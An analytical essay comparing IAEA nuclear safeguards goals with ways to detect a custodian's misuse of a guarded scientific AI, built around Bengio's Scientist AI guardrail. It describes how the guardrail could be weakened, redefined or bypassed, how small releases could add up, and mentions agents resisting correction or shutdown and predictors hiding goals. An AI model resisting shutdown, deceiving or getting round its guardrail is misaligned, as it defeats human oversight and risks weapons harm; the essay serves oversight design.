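# IAEA significant-quantity and timely-detection goals as a template for detecting misuse of a guarded AI

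## What do nuclear safeguards look for, and what would be the equivalent for a guarded AI?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries keep their civilian nuclear material out of weapons. Its inspectors count fuel assemblies, sample powders and solutions, review images from cameras in storage halls, and compare their findings with the records governments submit. These declarations, measurements and inspections are together called "safeguards". Since the late 1970s, the agency has planned safeguards around numerical goals for how much material matters, how soon inspectors should detect that it is missing, how likely they should be to detect it, and how many false alarms they can tolerate.

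A powerful scientific AI raises a similar problem. Its answers to hard questions in chemistry or biology could speed up medicine, but some of the same answers could help somebody make a weapon. Its owner might therefore restrict access to it, making it a guarded AI. The custodian is whoever holds the system and decides which questions go into it, whether a company, a government or a group of governments. Locks and passwords keep outsiders away but don't stop a custodian who wants the weapon. Nobody has set inspection goals for that case. The nuclear goals are the obvious ones to try copying, because the IAEA has been inspecting nuclear custodians since 1962.

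### Checking the government that holds the material

Nuclear safeguards are meant to detect whether a government is diverting nuclear material to make a bomb. The same government holds the material, keeps the accounts and lets the inspectors in. Guarding the material against thieves and terrorists is a separate job, called physical protection, and is the government's own responsibility.

The main legal basis for nuclear safeguards is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and agrees to let the IAEA verify that promise across all its peaceful nuclear activities.

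The IAEA has limited powers. The booklet *IAEA Safeguards* (IAEA, 1983) explains that states must report their own plants and material, and that the agency cannot force a country to sign a safeguards agreement or physically stop it from breaking one. The agency can find out about a breach and tell others. Elsewhere the IAEA likens itself to an "objective international auditor", which is a fair comparison. Most audits find nothing criminal, but they give outsiders better reason to trust an honest firm's books. Safeguards do the same for an honest government with suspicious neighbours. In the *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), the agency promises "credible" assurance and concedes that absolute assurance is impossible.

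After the treaty came into force, the IAEA's Board of Governors approved INFCIRC/153, the model for treaty members' agreements with the agency. Paragraph 28 defines the technical objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", whether the state wants the material for nuclear explosives or takes it "for purposes unknown". Another aim is "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection".

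Diversion here means that the state itself takes declared material out of peaceful use. Because diversion for unknown purposes also counts, an inspector who finds an unexplained gap in the plutonium stock can raise the matter without finding a bomb workshop or proving that anyone planned one.

The IAEA Bulletin records a complaint that inspectors put too much weight on this paragraph. Critics say that timely detection and deterrence have come to overshadow the state's basic undertaking, in paragraph 1 of the same agreement, to accept safeguards. For nuclear material this is mostly a disagreement about emphasis, because the undertaking exists. The complaint is more serious for AI because no treaty obliges the custodian of a scientific AI to accept inspection, so there is not yet any undertaking whose compliance detection goals could help measure.

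### Four numbers that the agreement left out

Paragraph 28 contains no figures. "Significant" and "timely" could mean almost anything, and an inspector who is planning next year's visits needs to know what they mean. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts what happened next. The task of defining the terms went to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts that advises the agency. SAGSI worked on the problem for several years and picked out four quantities that needed values:

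- the significant quantity, meaning the approximate amount of material with which the making of a nuclear explosive becomes a possibility that nobody can exclude;
- the detection time, meaning the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery;
- the detection probability, meaning the chance that inspection reveals a diversion of a stated size if one has happened;
- the false alarm probability, meaning the chance that inspection signals a diversion when none has happened.

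Paragraph 28 does not mention false alarms, but any inspectorate must account for them in its planning. Measurements of nuclear material always carry some error, so inspectors who treat smaller discrepancies as suspicious will catch more diversions but also accuse more innocent governments. The other quantities also depend on each other. If inspectors must be able to detect half the amount with the same instruments and sample sizes, either the detection probability falls or false alarms increase. A goal for one of the four quantities therefore means little until the others have values too.

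SAGSI proposed its values in 1977, including 8 kilograms for plutonium. Cochran criticizes several of the figures but stresses that SAGSI offered them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements. The agency accepted them on those terms. Its staff were still working out the details a year later. *Studies of Technical Criteria for the Application of IAEA Safeguards* (Shea, Tolchenkov and Hough, 1978) describes a system of technical criteria then being developed to clarify the treaty objective.

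The IAEA booklet states that such numbers "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and that policy has to enter the choice. It also separates the general detection goals from the inspection goals for a particular plant, which may be looser where instruments are poor or where the plant could not keep running under stricter inspection. The nuclear goals offer some reassurance to anyone setting goals for AI, because they began as an expert committee's best guess and the agency used them without waiting for proof that they were right.

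### A predictor, the code around it, and a guardrail

It is hard to test the idea on AI without a specific design in mind. Scientist AI is a good test case because its designers have described in some detail what components it would have and what they do not claim for it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and deep learning pioneer, proposed the design with his colleagues. LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing the system with a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany.

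*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) offered the idea as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act on their own in pursuit of goals. Its main concern was loss of control, because an agent whose goals differ from what its makers intended may resist correction or shutdown. The proposed system explains and predicts without pursuing goals. One component generates theories to account for the data, the other uses those theories to answer questions, and both track their uncertainty. According to the paper, such a system would speed up scientific research, check the proposed actions of other AIs, and help people build more capable AIs more safely. A system good enough to speed up scientific research is also likely to contain knowledge useful to a weapons designer.

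*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives the fuller account. Its central component is the predictor, a trained model that takes a statement in ordinary language, with some context, and returns a probability that the statement is true. The training data separate facts from reports of what people have claimed, so that "X is true" is always distinct from "somebody wrote that X is true". Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens in the world after people read its answers, which is meant to remove any incentive to distort an answer in order to bring something about.

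Around the predictor sits ordinary software, the scaffold, which passes questions in and answers out and may call on other tools. The guardrail is part of the scaffold, and it works as follows. The designers first name a harmful event. When a question arrives, the scaffold obtains the predictor's answer but holds it back. It then has the predictor estimate the probability of the harmful event if the answer goes out (p₁) and if it does not (p₀). The scaffold withholds the answer when

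ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. The left-hand side is the rise in the log-odds of harm that comes from releasing the answer.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a toy example in which a user submits the statement that certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the statement is true and a 30% chance that releasing that figure leads to harm. The user receives only the output "noprediction". If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, the formula would give a log-odds increase of about 3.7, meaning that release would multiply the odds of harm by roughly 42. Any threshold below 3.7 would block the answer.

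### What the safety case leaves open

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the probability of training a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if its use, guardrail included, would raise the log-odds of the harmful event above a second threshold, which covers the whole deployment rather than a single answer. The probability is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among predictors that fit the data about equally well, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. Nobody can currently compute either number directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, because a predictor that causes serious harm by deceit would have to understate danger in a coordinated way across many answers, and nothing in the training pushes it to do so.

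If they are right, the theorem shows that the predictor very probably has no hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate human misuse from its scope, along with honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. LawZero's public announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), repeats the exclusion.

The guardrail also judges answers one at a time, a gap that anyone from nuclear safeguards would recognise. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many individually acceptable releases could add up to a large effect. As an invented example, suppose α is 0.1, so that an answer passes if it raises the odds of harm by less than about 10%. If their effects on the log-odds add, fifty answers just under that limit would multiply the odds by almost 150, raising the chance of harm from one in ten thousand to about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues suggest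 dividing a total risk budget among the releases, and leave the choice among more elaborate schemes to future work. Such a budget would resemble a significant quantity, but it would limit what the system gives out, whereas an inspectorate would need one to judge what the custodian has taken.

Misuse by the custodian is the larger problem. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described how it could happen. Someone asks the system how to build a dangerous new weapon, reports back what happened after each step, and asks again. The answers and the person acting on them then form an agent without any guardrail, "maybe for military or economic purposes". They call for technical guardrails, security measures and law to prevent this. The custodian would ordinarily control the first two.

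The guardrail is software outside the predictor, and people choose its settings. Bengio and colleagues regard the choice of harmful event, for example, as a normative matter for people to settle. Whoever runs the code may be able to raise α, redefine the harmful event to exclude the custodian's own weapons programme, or bypass the guardrail and query the predictor directly. The predictor's honesty does not protect against this, because a weapons designer wants accurate, well-calibrated answers and the predictor is trained to give them. LawZero concedes that the method produces no "saint", because the predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle but has no attachment to the principle.

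Bengio and colleagues require every choice the scaffold makes to follow explicit, audited criteria, which is an advantage over a system whose restraint is hidden in its weights because it can make tampering easier to see. But an audit by the custodian's own staff is weak evidence when the custodian is the suspect. Dividing control among several governments, as Bengio has proposed, would give each a reason to watch the others, though they would also need a way to see what the system is used for. The guardrail protects answers roughly as fences and guards protect plutonium, by stopping users the custodian wants to stop. The design includes no equivalent of IAEA inspections.

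### What it would mean to divert an answer

For a guarded AI, diversion would mean that people entrusted with it used its answers for weapons work. The nuclear rules help distinguish the ways this can happen. In a state whose agreement covers all its nuclear material, the IAEA tries to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities elsewhere in the country.

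Each has a plausible equivalent for a guarded AI. A custodian might ask the AI a question as part of a declared medical project, then give the answer to a weapons team. It might keep some questions out of the records, much as a government could put undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor to make plutonium. Or the custodian might run a second copy of the AI in a building inspectors don't know about.

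The comparison is weakest when it comes to detecting losses. The IAEA booklet gives several reasons why governments singled out nuclear material for international inspection, although poison gases and bacteria are also dangerous. Among them, nuclear material was scarce and expensive in the early years, and its physical properties make it easy to detect and measure accurately. Inspectors can therefore discover that somebody has removed plutonium from a store by measuring what is left. But if a custodian passes an AI's answer to a weapons laboratory, counting what remains will never reveal it, because the answer is still in the log, unchanged, and the medical project can go on using it.

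The phrase "purposes unknown" is also less useful for a guarded AI. If plutonium is missing, that is evidence enough, and inspectors don't have to establish a motive. Nothing goes missing when an AI answers a question, so an inspectorate would have to examine what the custodian asked and why, or else treat any question without a declared use as the equivalent of missing material. The second option is closer to nuclear practice, but it assumes that the inspectorate can see every question and that honest scientists can say in advance what their questions are for, which curious people often can't do.

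The nuclear goals also rested on physical facts as well as policy judgments. A bomb needs a certain mass of metal, and turning diverted material into that metal takes a certain time. It is much less clear that a body of answers has anything comparable to a mass, or that anyone could estimate the time needed to get from an answer to a weapon. Goals for a guarded AI would need both an amount and a time, along with error rates that a custodian could not dismiss as arbitrary, and it is an open question whether any of these can be given defensible values.

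## How did the IAEA decide how much material matters?

If a few grams of plutonium seem to be missing from a large plant, the likeliest explanation is a measurement error. If several kilograms are missing, somebody may be making a bomb. The IAEA marks the difference with the significant quantity, or SQ, the point at which the possibility of a bomb "cannot be excluded". The figure depends on the material, and the IAEA lists the current values in its 2022 glossary:

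| Material | Type | One significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (containing less than 80% plutonium-238) | Direct-use | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | Direct-use | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | Direct-use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | Indirect-use | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
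| Thorium | Indirect-use | 20 tonnes of thorium |

A government could make direct-use material into a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation. Indirect-use material needs one of those steps first. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, from about 0.7% in natural uranium. Irradiation means putting uranium or thorium into a reactor, which turns some of it into plutonium or uranium-233. The table's figures for enriched uranium cover only the uranium-235, so the total weight of one SQ is about 28 kilograms at 90% enrichment and 125 kilograms at 20%.

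### Estimates for a first bomb

The direct-use figures began as estimates of how much material one bomb would take. The IAEA's 1983 booklet calls these estimates "threshold amounts" and cites a 1967 United Nations report as their source. They include material unavoidably lost in manufacturing, so they are larger than a critical mass, the minimum needed for an explosive chain reaction. The agency accepted that the nuclear-weapon states could use less with highly sophisticated techniques, but it set these techniques aside as special cases.

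The threshold amounts refer to plutonium and uranium of nearly ideal weapons quality. The agency kept the weights but applied them to a much wider range of material. Its 8-kilogram figure covers almost any plutonium, including plutonium in spent fuel from power stations, and its 25-kilogram figure covers all uranium enriched to 20% or more. A single figure for each material is easier to administer than a sliding scale, but it treats material that is harder to use in a weapon as if it were the best available.

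The indirect-use figure for uranium is three times larger, at 75 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly the amount in 10 tonnes of natural uranium. A larger figure makes sense because an enrichment plant leaves some uranium-235 in its waste stream, so a bomb-maker has to start with more than ends up in the metal. But the allowance is crude because it is the same at every enrichment level below 20%, where direct-use material begins. Cochran calculated in 2005 that uranium at 20% loses almost none of its uranium-235 on the way to weapon grade, so one indirect-use SQ of it would yield about three direct-use ones. The 75-kilogram figure therefore most overstates the material needed for a bomb when the uranium is just below 20%.

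All of these figures apply to a state that has no nuclear weapons yet. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium*, quote an IAEA paper's explanation that the values relate to a "first nuclear explosive". The agency remarked in 1983 that a single SQ would have hardly any political or military meaning in a nuclear-weapon state. This would be a problem if safeguards were ever applied fully to such states. Diplomats have long discussed a treaty to ban the production of material for weapons, and some of its members would hold large stocks that no inspector has checked. *Addressing Disparities in a Non-Discriminatory Fissile Material Treaty* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists the meaning of "significant quantity" among the matters that negotiators would have to settle.

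### From a weight to an inspection

The SQ is a planning figure for the whole system, and inspectors may look for smaller or larger amounts in a particular building. The IAEA gave some examples in 1983. At a typical research reactor, inspectors count the fuel assemblies and aim to notice if a single one is missing, although it would normally hold no more than 400 grams of highly enriched uranium. They also count individual assemblies at light-water reactors, the most common kind of power reactor, where each assembly holds at most about half an SQ of plutonium.

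Counting won't reveal a dummy assembly, so inspectors also measure a random sample of the assemblies. The goal of these measurements is to detect the loss of enough assemblies to contain one SQ. Losses are harder to detect at plants that handle powders, liquids and gases, because the error in measuring a large stock can exceed one SQ. At a few plants making low-enriched fuel, the agency had to settle for a goal of up to five SQs.

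A state might also take the material slowly. The IAEA calls it abrupt diversion when a state removes one SQ in a single action, and protracted diversion when it takes small amounts that add up to one SQ between one full stocktaking and the next. A smaller removal may still count as abrupt if it is a large share of what the plant declared.

The agency has since moved from standard inspection rules for each type of plant towards a separate plan for each country. *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion*, which looks back over the fifteen years after a 1990 study of plutonium plants, found that the detection goals had not changed but that the agency no longer applied them everywhere. The SQ is still central to planning. Planners now work out "acquisition paths", the sequences of steps by which a country could obtain one SQ in metal form. They can then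 set a target such as the probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a given period.

### Are the figures too high?

In August 1994 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, called on the IAEA to cut its direct-use values eightfold, from 8 kilograms to 1 for plutonium and uranium-233, and from 25 to 3 for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Cochran and Paine, who wrote the group's report, called the existing values "technically indefensible", even for a country making its first bomb with simple technology and even after allowing for losses. The IAEA itself said its plutonium threshold was too high, according to a Wall Street Journal headline from the same week (included in the report's appendix), but the threshold stayed at 8 kilograms.

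Much of the disagreement is about how skilled a bomb-maker the IAEA should assume. The IAEA had set aside sophisticated techniques because it believed only the weapon states could manage them. Cochran and Paine reply that American designers knew those techniques by the early 1950s and that the key information has since reached the open literature. Safeguards apply to Germany and Japan as well as to countries with little industry, so they think the IAEA should base the SQ on a capable bomb-maker everywhere.

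They also object to the allowance for losses. They argue that a bomb-maker can recover much of the scrap, so adding the allowance to the SQ only makes inspectors tolerate larger gaps. Because a government could take a little material from each of several plants, they would set the SQ well below the amount needed for one bomb.

The IAEA had considered that last possibility in 1983 under the name "partitioning". It judged the strategy unattractive because many plants and their staff would have to act together, with a high risk of discovery. It also thought inspections strict enough to counter it would be politically unacceptable. The argument about coordination is reasonable for a large industry with many owners, but less reassuring where one ministry runs every plant.

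The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium in its accounting, half the IAEA's figure, which gives the critics some support. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, attributes the gap to different assumptions about the adversary. If so, both figures can be sensible, but readers can't tell from the numbers alone that they assume different adversaries.

Moore wrote mainly to correct two descriptions people often give of the SQ: that it is the minimum needed for a bomb, and that it is roughly the amount in one bomb. He prefers the agency's exact wording, which refers to a possibility that "cannot be excluded". He is clearly right about the minimum. The second description is better supported than he allows, since the IAEA set its direct-use values to match the estimated weights for a single device.

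The exact wording of the definition doesn't help the agency much either. If a competent government could make a bomb from half an SQ, then the possibility of a bomb cannot be excluded at that amount, and the SQ should be lower by the agency's own definition. I doubt anyone at the IAEA reads the definition that literally, but it is fair for critics to do so.

### What a smaller figure would cost

The practical objection to a lower SQ is the cost of more inspections. Moore explains that the IAEA wants to inspect often enough that nobody can divert an SQ between visits. If the plutonium value fell from 8 kilograms to 4, inspections would have to be about twice as frequent. By the same proportion, the eightfold cut would require about eight times as many. Moore says the agency is already chronically short of money, so any change to the SQ becomes a political quarrel among its members.

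The IAEA's workload is already large. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, checked more than 24,000 seals and kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running.

Moore's doubling is a rule of thumb that fits some sites better than others. An inspector who counts assemblies holding half an SQ each would already notice 4 kilograms of missing plutonium. Lowering the SQ there would mean measuring larger samples, but perhaps making few extra visits.

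The burden would be heavier at plants that process loose material. Cochran and Paine give the simplified example of a plant that makes plutonium fuel. Each year about 15 kilograms of plutonium go in and don't come out, and the operator explains that the material has stuck inside the equipment. Instruments can measure the stuck plutonium to within perhaps 10%, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kilograms a year. With an SQ of 8 kilograms, the uncertainty takes about five years to become alarming. With an SQ of 1 kilogram, the agency would have to ask for a shutdown and clean-out within the first year. The operator loses production during each shutdown, and the lower SQ would require shutdowns much more often.

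Cochran and Paine report that defenders of the old values cited the safeguards budget and the inability of some plants to meet even the existing standard. These are good reasons to inspect less than one would like, but they don't show that a bomb takes 8 kilograms. The agency already sets its inspection goals separately from the SQ, so it could lower the SQ and keep looser goals wherever money or instruments fell short. Everyone would then see how large the shortfall was, which may be one reason governments have been slow to ask for this change.

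Moore argues that if a government could divert enough material for a weapon without reaching the current SQ, the system has a "hole" that its members should recognise and keep under review. He does not call for a particular new value. For a fuller discussion, he points to a 2016 article by Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko on whether it is time for a closer look at the values.

### The line at 20%

The more pressing dispute today concerns the boundary between direct-use and indirect-use uranium. Under the IAEA's table, one SQ of uranium weighs 125 kilograms at exactly 20% enrichment and about 375 kilograms just below it, though the metal itself doesn't change that abruptly.

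For decades this hardly mattered, because ordinary power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Many proposed small reactors would use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), enriched to between 10% and 20%. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, notes that these designs have caused little concern about weapons because their fuel stays below the 20% line.

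In June 2024 five scientists, including Richard Garwin, Frank von Hippel and Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, challenged that complacency in the journal *Science*. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, answered that existing international frameworks could manage the risks of HALEU. It urged policymakers to focus on practical rather than theoretical dangers, and it opposed any unilateral US move to lower the enrichment limit.

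*NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), a notice from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, reported that the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) was planning to have the National Academies study the matter further. The NNSA's head named reactor type and the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel as important factors. The IAEA's table accounts for enrichment and quantity, but it has no separate values for reactor type or fuel form.

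The origin of the line is somewhat obscure. In *Declassified cable reinforces proliferation concerns about high-assay low-enriched uranium fuel*, Lyman (2025) used a newly released document from nearly fifty years ago to help trace what he called the "murky origins" of the safeguards system. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which published the article, said its message was that small reactors using this fuel urgently needed an international review. The article prompted Moore's note on the SQ a month later.

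### Why a disputed number still works

The IAEA said in 1983 that policy must enter into its detection goals, and the history of the SQ shows where it did. Physics determines the least material that will explode in a given design, but the agency had to decide how skilled a designer to guard against, how much scrap to allow for, and whether to use one figure for both good and bad plutonium. It also insisted that its goals "must be politically realistic", which no measurement could establish. The provisional values were still in the glossary in 2022, forty-five years after SAGSI proposed them.

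Although the significant quantity has mixed origins, it can still support an accusation against a government because it refers to material that both sides can measure. Inspectors and plant operators can weigh plutonium separately, compare results, and measure again if they disagree. They can agree on how much plutonium there is without agreeing on the operator's motives, or even on how dangerous the plutonium is.

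Plutonium is also approximately conserved. A government that takes 8 kilograms from a store leaves 8 kilograms less there, and it cannot copy the metal and return the original. Reactors create and destroy plutonium, and all of it slowly decays, but physicists can calculate the rates. The records should therefore match the stock, apart from measurement error and material stuck in the pipes.

Amounts also add up, so inspectors can treat a slow series of thefts as seriously as one large one. Shafaq News, citing Reuters, reported in 2026 that Iran had yet to account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If all of it were at 60%, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 SQs. That agrees with the IAEA's warning, in the same news report, that the material would be enough for about 10 weapons if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA (2026) also wrote that it had reminded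 Iran of the agency's goal of detecting the diversion of one SQ of highly enriched uranium within a month.

Regulators can add different materials together. Cochran and Paine write that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts each gram of plutonium or uranium-233 as 2.5 grams of uranium-235, and applies its strictest security rules once the total reaches 5,000 grams. The IAEA has its own rules for mixtures.

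Finally, the unit needs a minimum, a mass of plutonium below which no designer can make a bomb. Cochran and Paine accepted that this minimum exists but disputed where it lies. Because it exists, an inspectorate can let small discrepancies pass without giving up on its purpose, and an honest plant operator can lose a few grams in a filter without becoming a suspect. Lowering the SQ would make inspections stricter and more expensive, but inspectors could keep using the same scales and ledgers.

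## How soon must a diversion be found?

The IAEA bases its detection deadlines on conversion time, its estimate of how long a government would need to turn diverted material into finished metal bomb components. The estimate excludes the time needed to move the material to the workshop and to assemble the weapon.

Conversion time depends mainly on what the government takes. Plutonium metal only needs shaping, while plutonium oxide needs a chemical step first. Spent fuel must be reprocessed to separate the plutonium from highly radioactive waste, and low-enriched uranium needs more enrichment. The table lists the conversion times estimated in the IAEA's 2022 glossary alongside the agency's timeliness detection goals, which are its targets for the maximum time between a diversion and its detection.

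| Diverted material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

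The estimates are for a government that has done everything except obtain the material. All its conversion and manufacturing plants exist, and its engineers have practised by making dummy components from substitute materials. They have also built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. Few governments would be so well prepared. But according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the agency set the goals on the assumption that nobody could rule out a state's technical ability to process the material it took. The agency had reasoned in much the same way about the significant quantity (SQ).

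### From a conversion time to an inspection date

Conversion time affects inspection planning through the detection time, the longest delay allowed before a diversion is discovered. According to an earlier edition of the glossary, which Cochran reproduces, the detection time should roughly equal the conversion time under the pessimistic assumptions above. The agency then sets a timeliness goal for each broad category of material, which helps determine how often inspectors check it. Separated plutonium needs checking about once a month, spent fuel every three months, and natural uranium once a year.

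The 2022 glossary defines detection time slightly differently, as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on the way to a weapon, so the inspectors' deadline now depends more directly on what the government could do next. The glossary's chapter on safeguards concepts no longer lists the three goals, but the agency still uses them. It reminded Iran of the one-month goal on 30 July 2025, some weeks after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites (IAEA, 2025). By that November the agency was calling verification of Iran's enriched uranium "long overdue" (IAEA, 2025), and inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites a year later, as Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

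The timeliness goals apply to abrupt diversion, which inspectors look for with checks between full stocktakings. Slow diversion is more likely to show up when inspectors compare a whole period's records with the measured stock. Most plants take stock about once a year, so the first few hundred grams taken may be missing for many months before anyone has a chance to notice.

The delay is less serious than it seems, because a government that needs 8 kilograms can't finish its bomb with the first few hundred grams. A bigger difficulty is that the diversion may span more than one accounting period. Suppose a government takes 8 kilograms of plutonium evenly over a year, starting halfway through a one-year accounting period. Each period then shows a gap of only 4 kilograms, and inspectors have to compare successive periods to see the whole amount.

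A government can also defeat an inspection that happens on time by having one plant lend material to another while the inspectors are there. The glossary lists this kind of borrowing as a way to conceal a diversion. Monthly visits to each plant would not expose it unless inspectors checked the plants at the same time or sealed the material so that nobody could move it unnoticed.

### Is a month too long?

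Cochran tested the shortest conversion time against the Hiroshima bomb. He estimates that the Oak Ridge enrichment plant had produced about 67 kilograms of highly enriched uranium by 14 July 1945, only 3 kilograms more than the bomb contained. Shipments to Los Alamos took about two days, and the last finished components left by air on 26 July. Allowing for some losses, Los Alamos must have made the last components in nine days or less. The bomb used more than one SQ and had several uranium components. A modern implosion weapon might need only one or two components, so 7–10 days seems a reasonable estimate for a prepared government today.

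The agency's reason for then allowing a month is harder to see. Suppose inspectors visit a store of highly enriched uranium metal on the first of every month. A government that removes one SQ on 2 March could have its components by 12 March, twenty days before the next visit. Even if it chose the day at random, an inspection would come within ten days only about a third of the time.

Cochran calls the gap "puzzling". It may exist partly because the goals use broader categories than the conversion times do. Metal shares its one-month goal with oxides, solutions and scrap, which the IAEA estimates could take up to three weeks to convert. The other two goals equal the longest conversion times in their categories, so metal is the only form whose goal is several times longer than its conversion time.

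Cochran would set every goal at the bottom of the IAEA's estimated range, which would mean about a week for unirradiated direct-use material, one month for irradiated fuel and three months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors would have to make roughly three or four times as many timeliness checks.

He also thinks some of the longer estimates should be shorter. Chemists could turn a few SQs of plutonium compounds into metal within days, so he sees little reason to allow three weeks. A country with its own reprocessing plant could take plutonium after the plant had separated it, which makes the 1–3 months for irradiated fuel irrelevant. Low-enriched uranium in fresh power-reactor fuel, at about 4% uranium-235, can need over 80% less enrichment work than natural uranium, but both fall under the one-year goal.

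The line at 20% enrichment causes trouble here too. Unirradiated uranium just above the line has a one-month deadline and uranium just below it has a year, although a government would need little extra time to enrich the less enriched material past the line. If more reactors use fuel just under 20%, the one-year goal for that fuel will be hard to defend.

The agency can shorten the delay without visiting more often. It has received data remotely from equipment at nuclear plants since 1999, and by the end of 2013 it had 278 such systems running at 123 facilities. It could also inspect without warning at 50 facilities in 23 countries. Unannounced visits can be useful even when they are infrequent, because a government can no longer divert material the day after inspectors leave and count on a month without another visit.

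Some operators also send regular "mailbox" declarations about what their plants are doing. The system time-stamps each one, and the operator cannot take it back. Inspectors can then visit at random and check the plant against a record the operator wrote before knowing they were coming.

### Detection may still come too late

Cochran's second criticism is that a month is far too short for diplomacy to stop the weapon, even though he also considers it too long to catch a government before it finishes its components. In his view, there isn't even time for the IAEA's staff to report to the agency's Board of Governors and for the Board to report to the UN Security Council.

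The criticisms are consistent with each other if we distinguish timely detection from timely warning. Detection is timely if inspectors discover the diversion within the period the agency has set, but that gives timely warning only if other governments still have enough time to stop the weapon from being built. An inspectorate could therefore meet every goal in the table without ever giving a timely warning.

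In *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, James Larrimore sides with the stricter test. He argues that the main purpose of inspection should be "early warning" to the Board, so that governments have time to act. Larrimore was technical secretary of the project that wrote the agency's Safeguards Criteria, the rules on how often and how thoroughly to inspect each type of plant.

His account of Iran shows how slowly governments can act. The IAEA's director general reported in June 2003 that Iran had failed to declare imported uranium and the facilities that stored it. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, and the Security Council passed its first resolutions on the matter in 2006. Nobody had found an SQ of bomb-ready metal missing. Governments might move faster if somebody did, but they would still have to shorten a process of about three years to less than two weeks.

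Cochran concludes that no inspection schedule can solve this problem for the most dangerous materials. He would bar countries without nuclear weapons from holding an SQ of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and from running enrichment plants or any reprocessing plant of pilot size or larger. A government that wanted a weapon would then have to start with material that takes longer to convert.

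His conclusion follows if the purpose is to give warning, but governments would be hard to persuade. The non-proliferation treaty says that nothing in it affects its members' "inalienable right" to develop peaceful nuclear energy, without discrimination. Countries with civilian enrichment or reprocessing plants would have to give them up, while the nuclear-weapon states kept theirs.

The usual defence of the existing goals is that discovery can deter a government even when it comes too late to prevent the weapon. Deterrence is part of the agreed objective of safeguards. A government considering a diversion has to think about what other countries will do when they find out. Even if they find out in the fifth week, it might face sanctions or an attack on its plants when it has perhaps only one untested bomb.

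This is a good argument, but it depends on what the government expects to happen after discovery. Other countries may hesitate to attack or isolate a government that already has a bomb, which would make late discovery less of a deterrent. The IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", though it expects deterrence to rise as detection improves. Nobody can count the governments that considered a diversion and decided against it, so the record can't show how much deterrence would be lost by extending a one-month goal to two.

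### Iraq's two programmes

In August 1990, soon after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered a crash programme to turn safeguarded reactor fuel into a weapon within six months. Iraq had belonged to the non-proliferation treaty for two decades, and its highly enriched uranium was under IAEA inspection. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) describes the plan, in which technicians would extract the uranium from the fuel, enrich some of it further and put it into a bomb.

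The agency found no breach when it checked Iraq in November 1990, about three months after the order. According to the London Review of Books (1991), inspectors who returned the following May reported that nobody had diverted the safeguarded fuel. Both findings could be correct, because the inspectors were checking the fuel, and preparations to use it would not necessarily have changed what they counted. Outsiders learned of the crash programme only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had supervised Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in August 1995.

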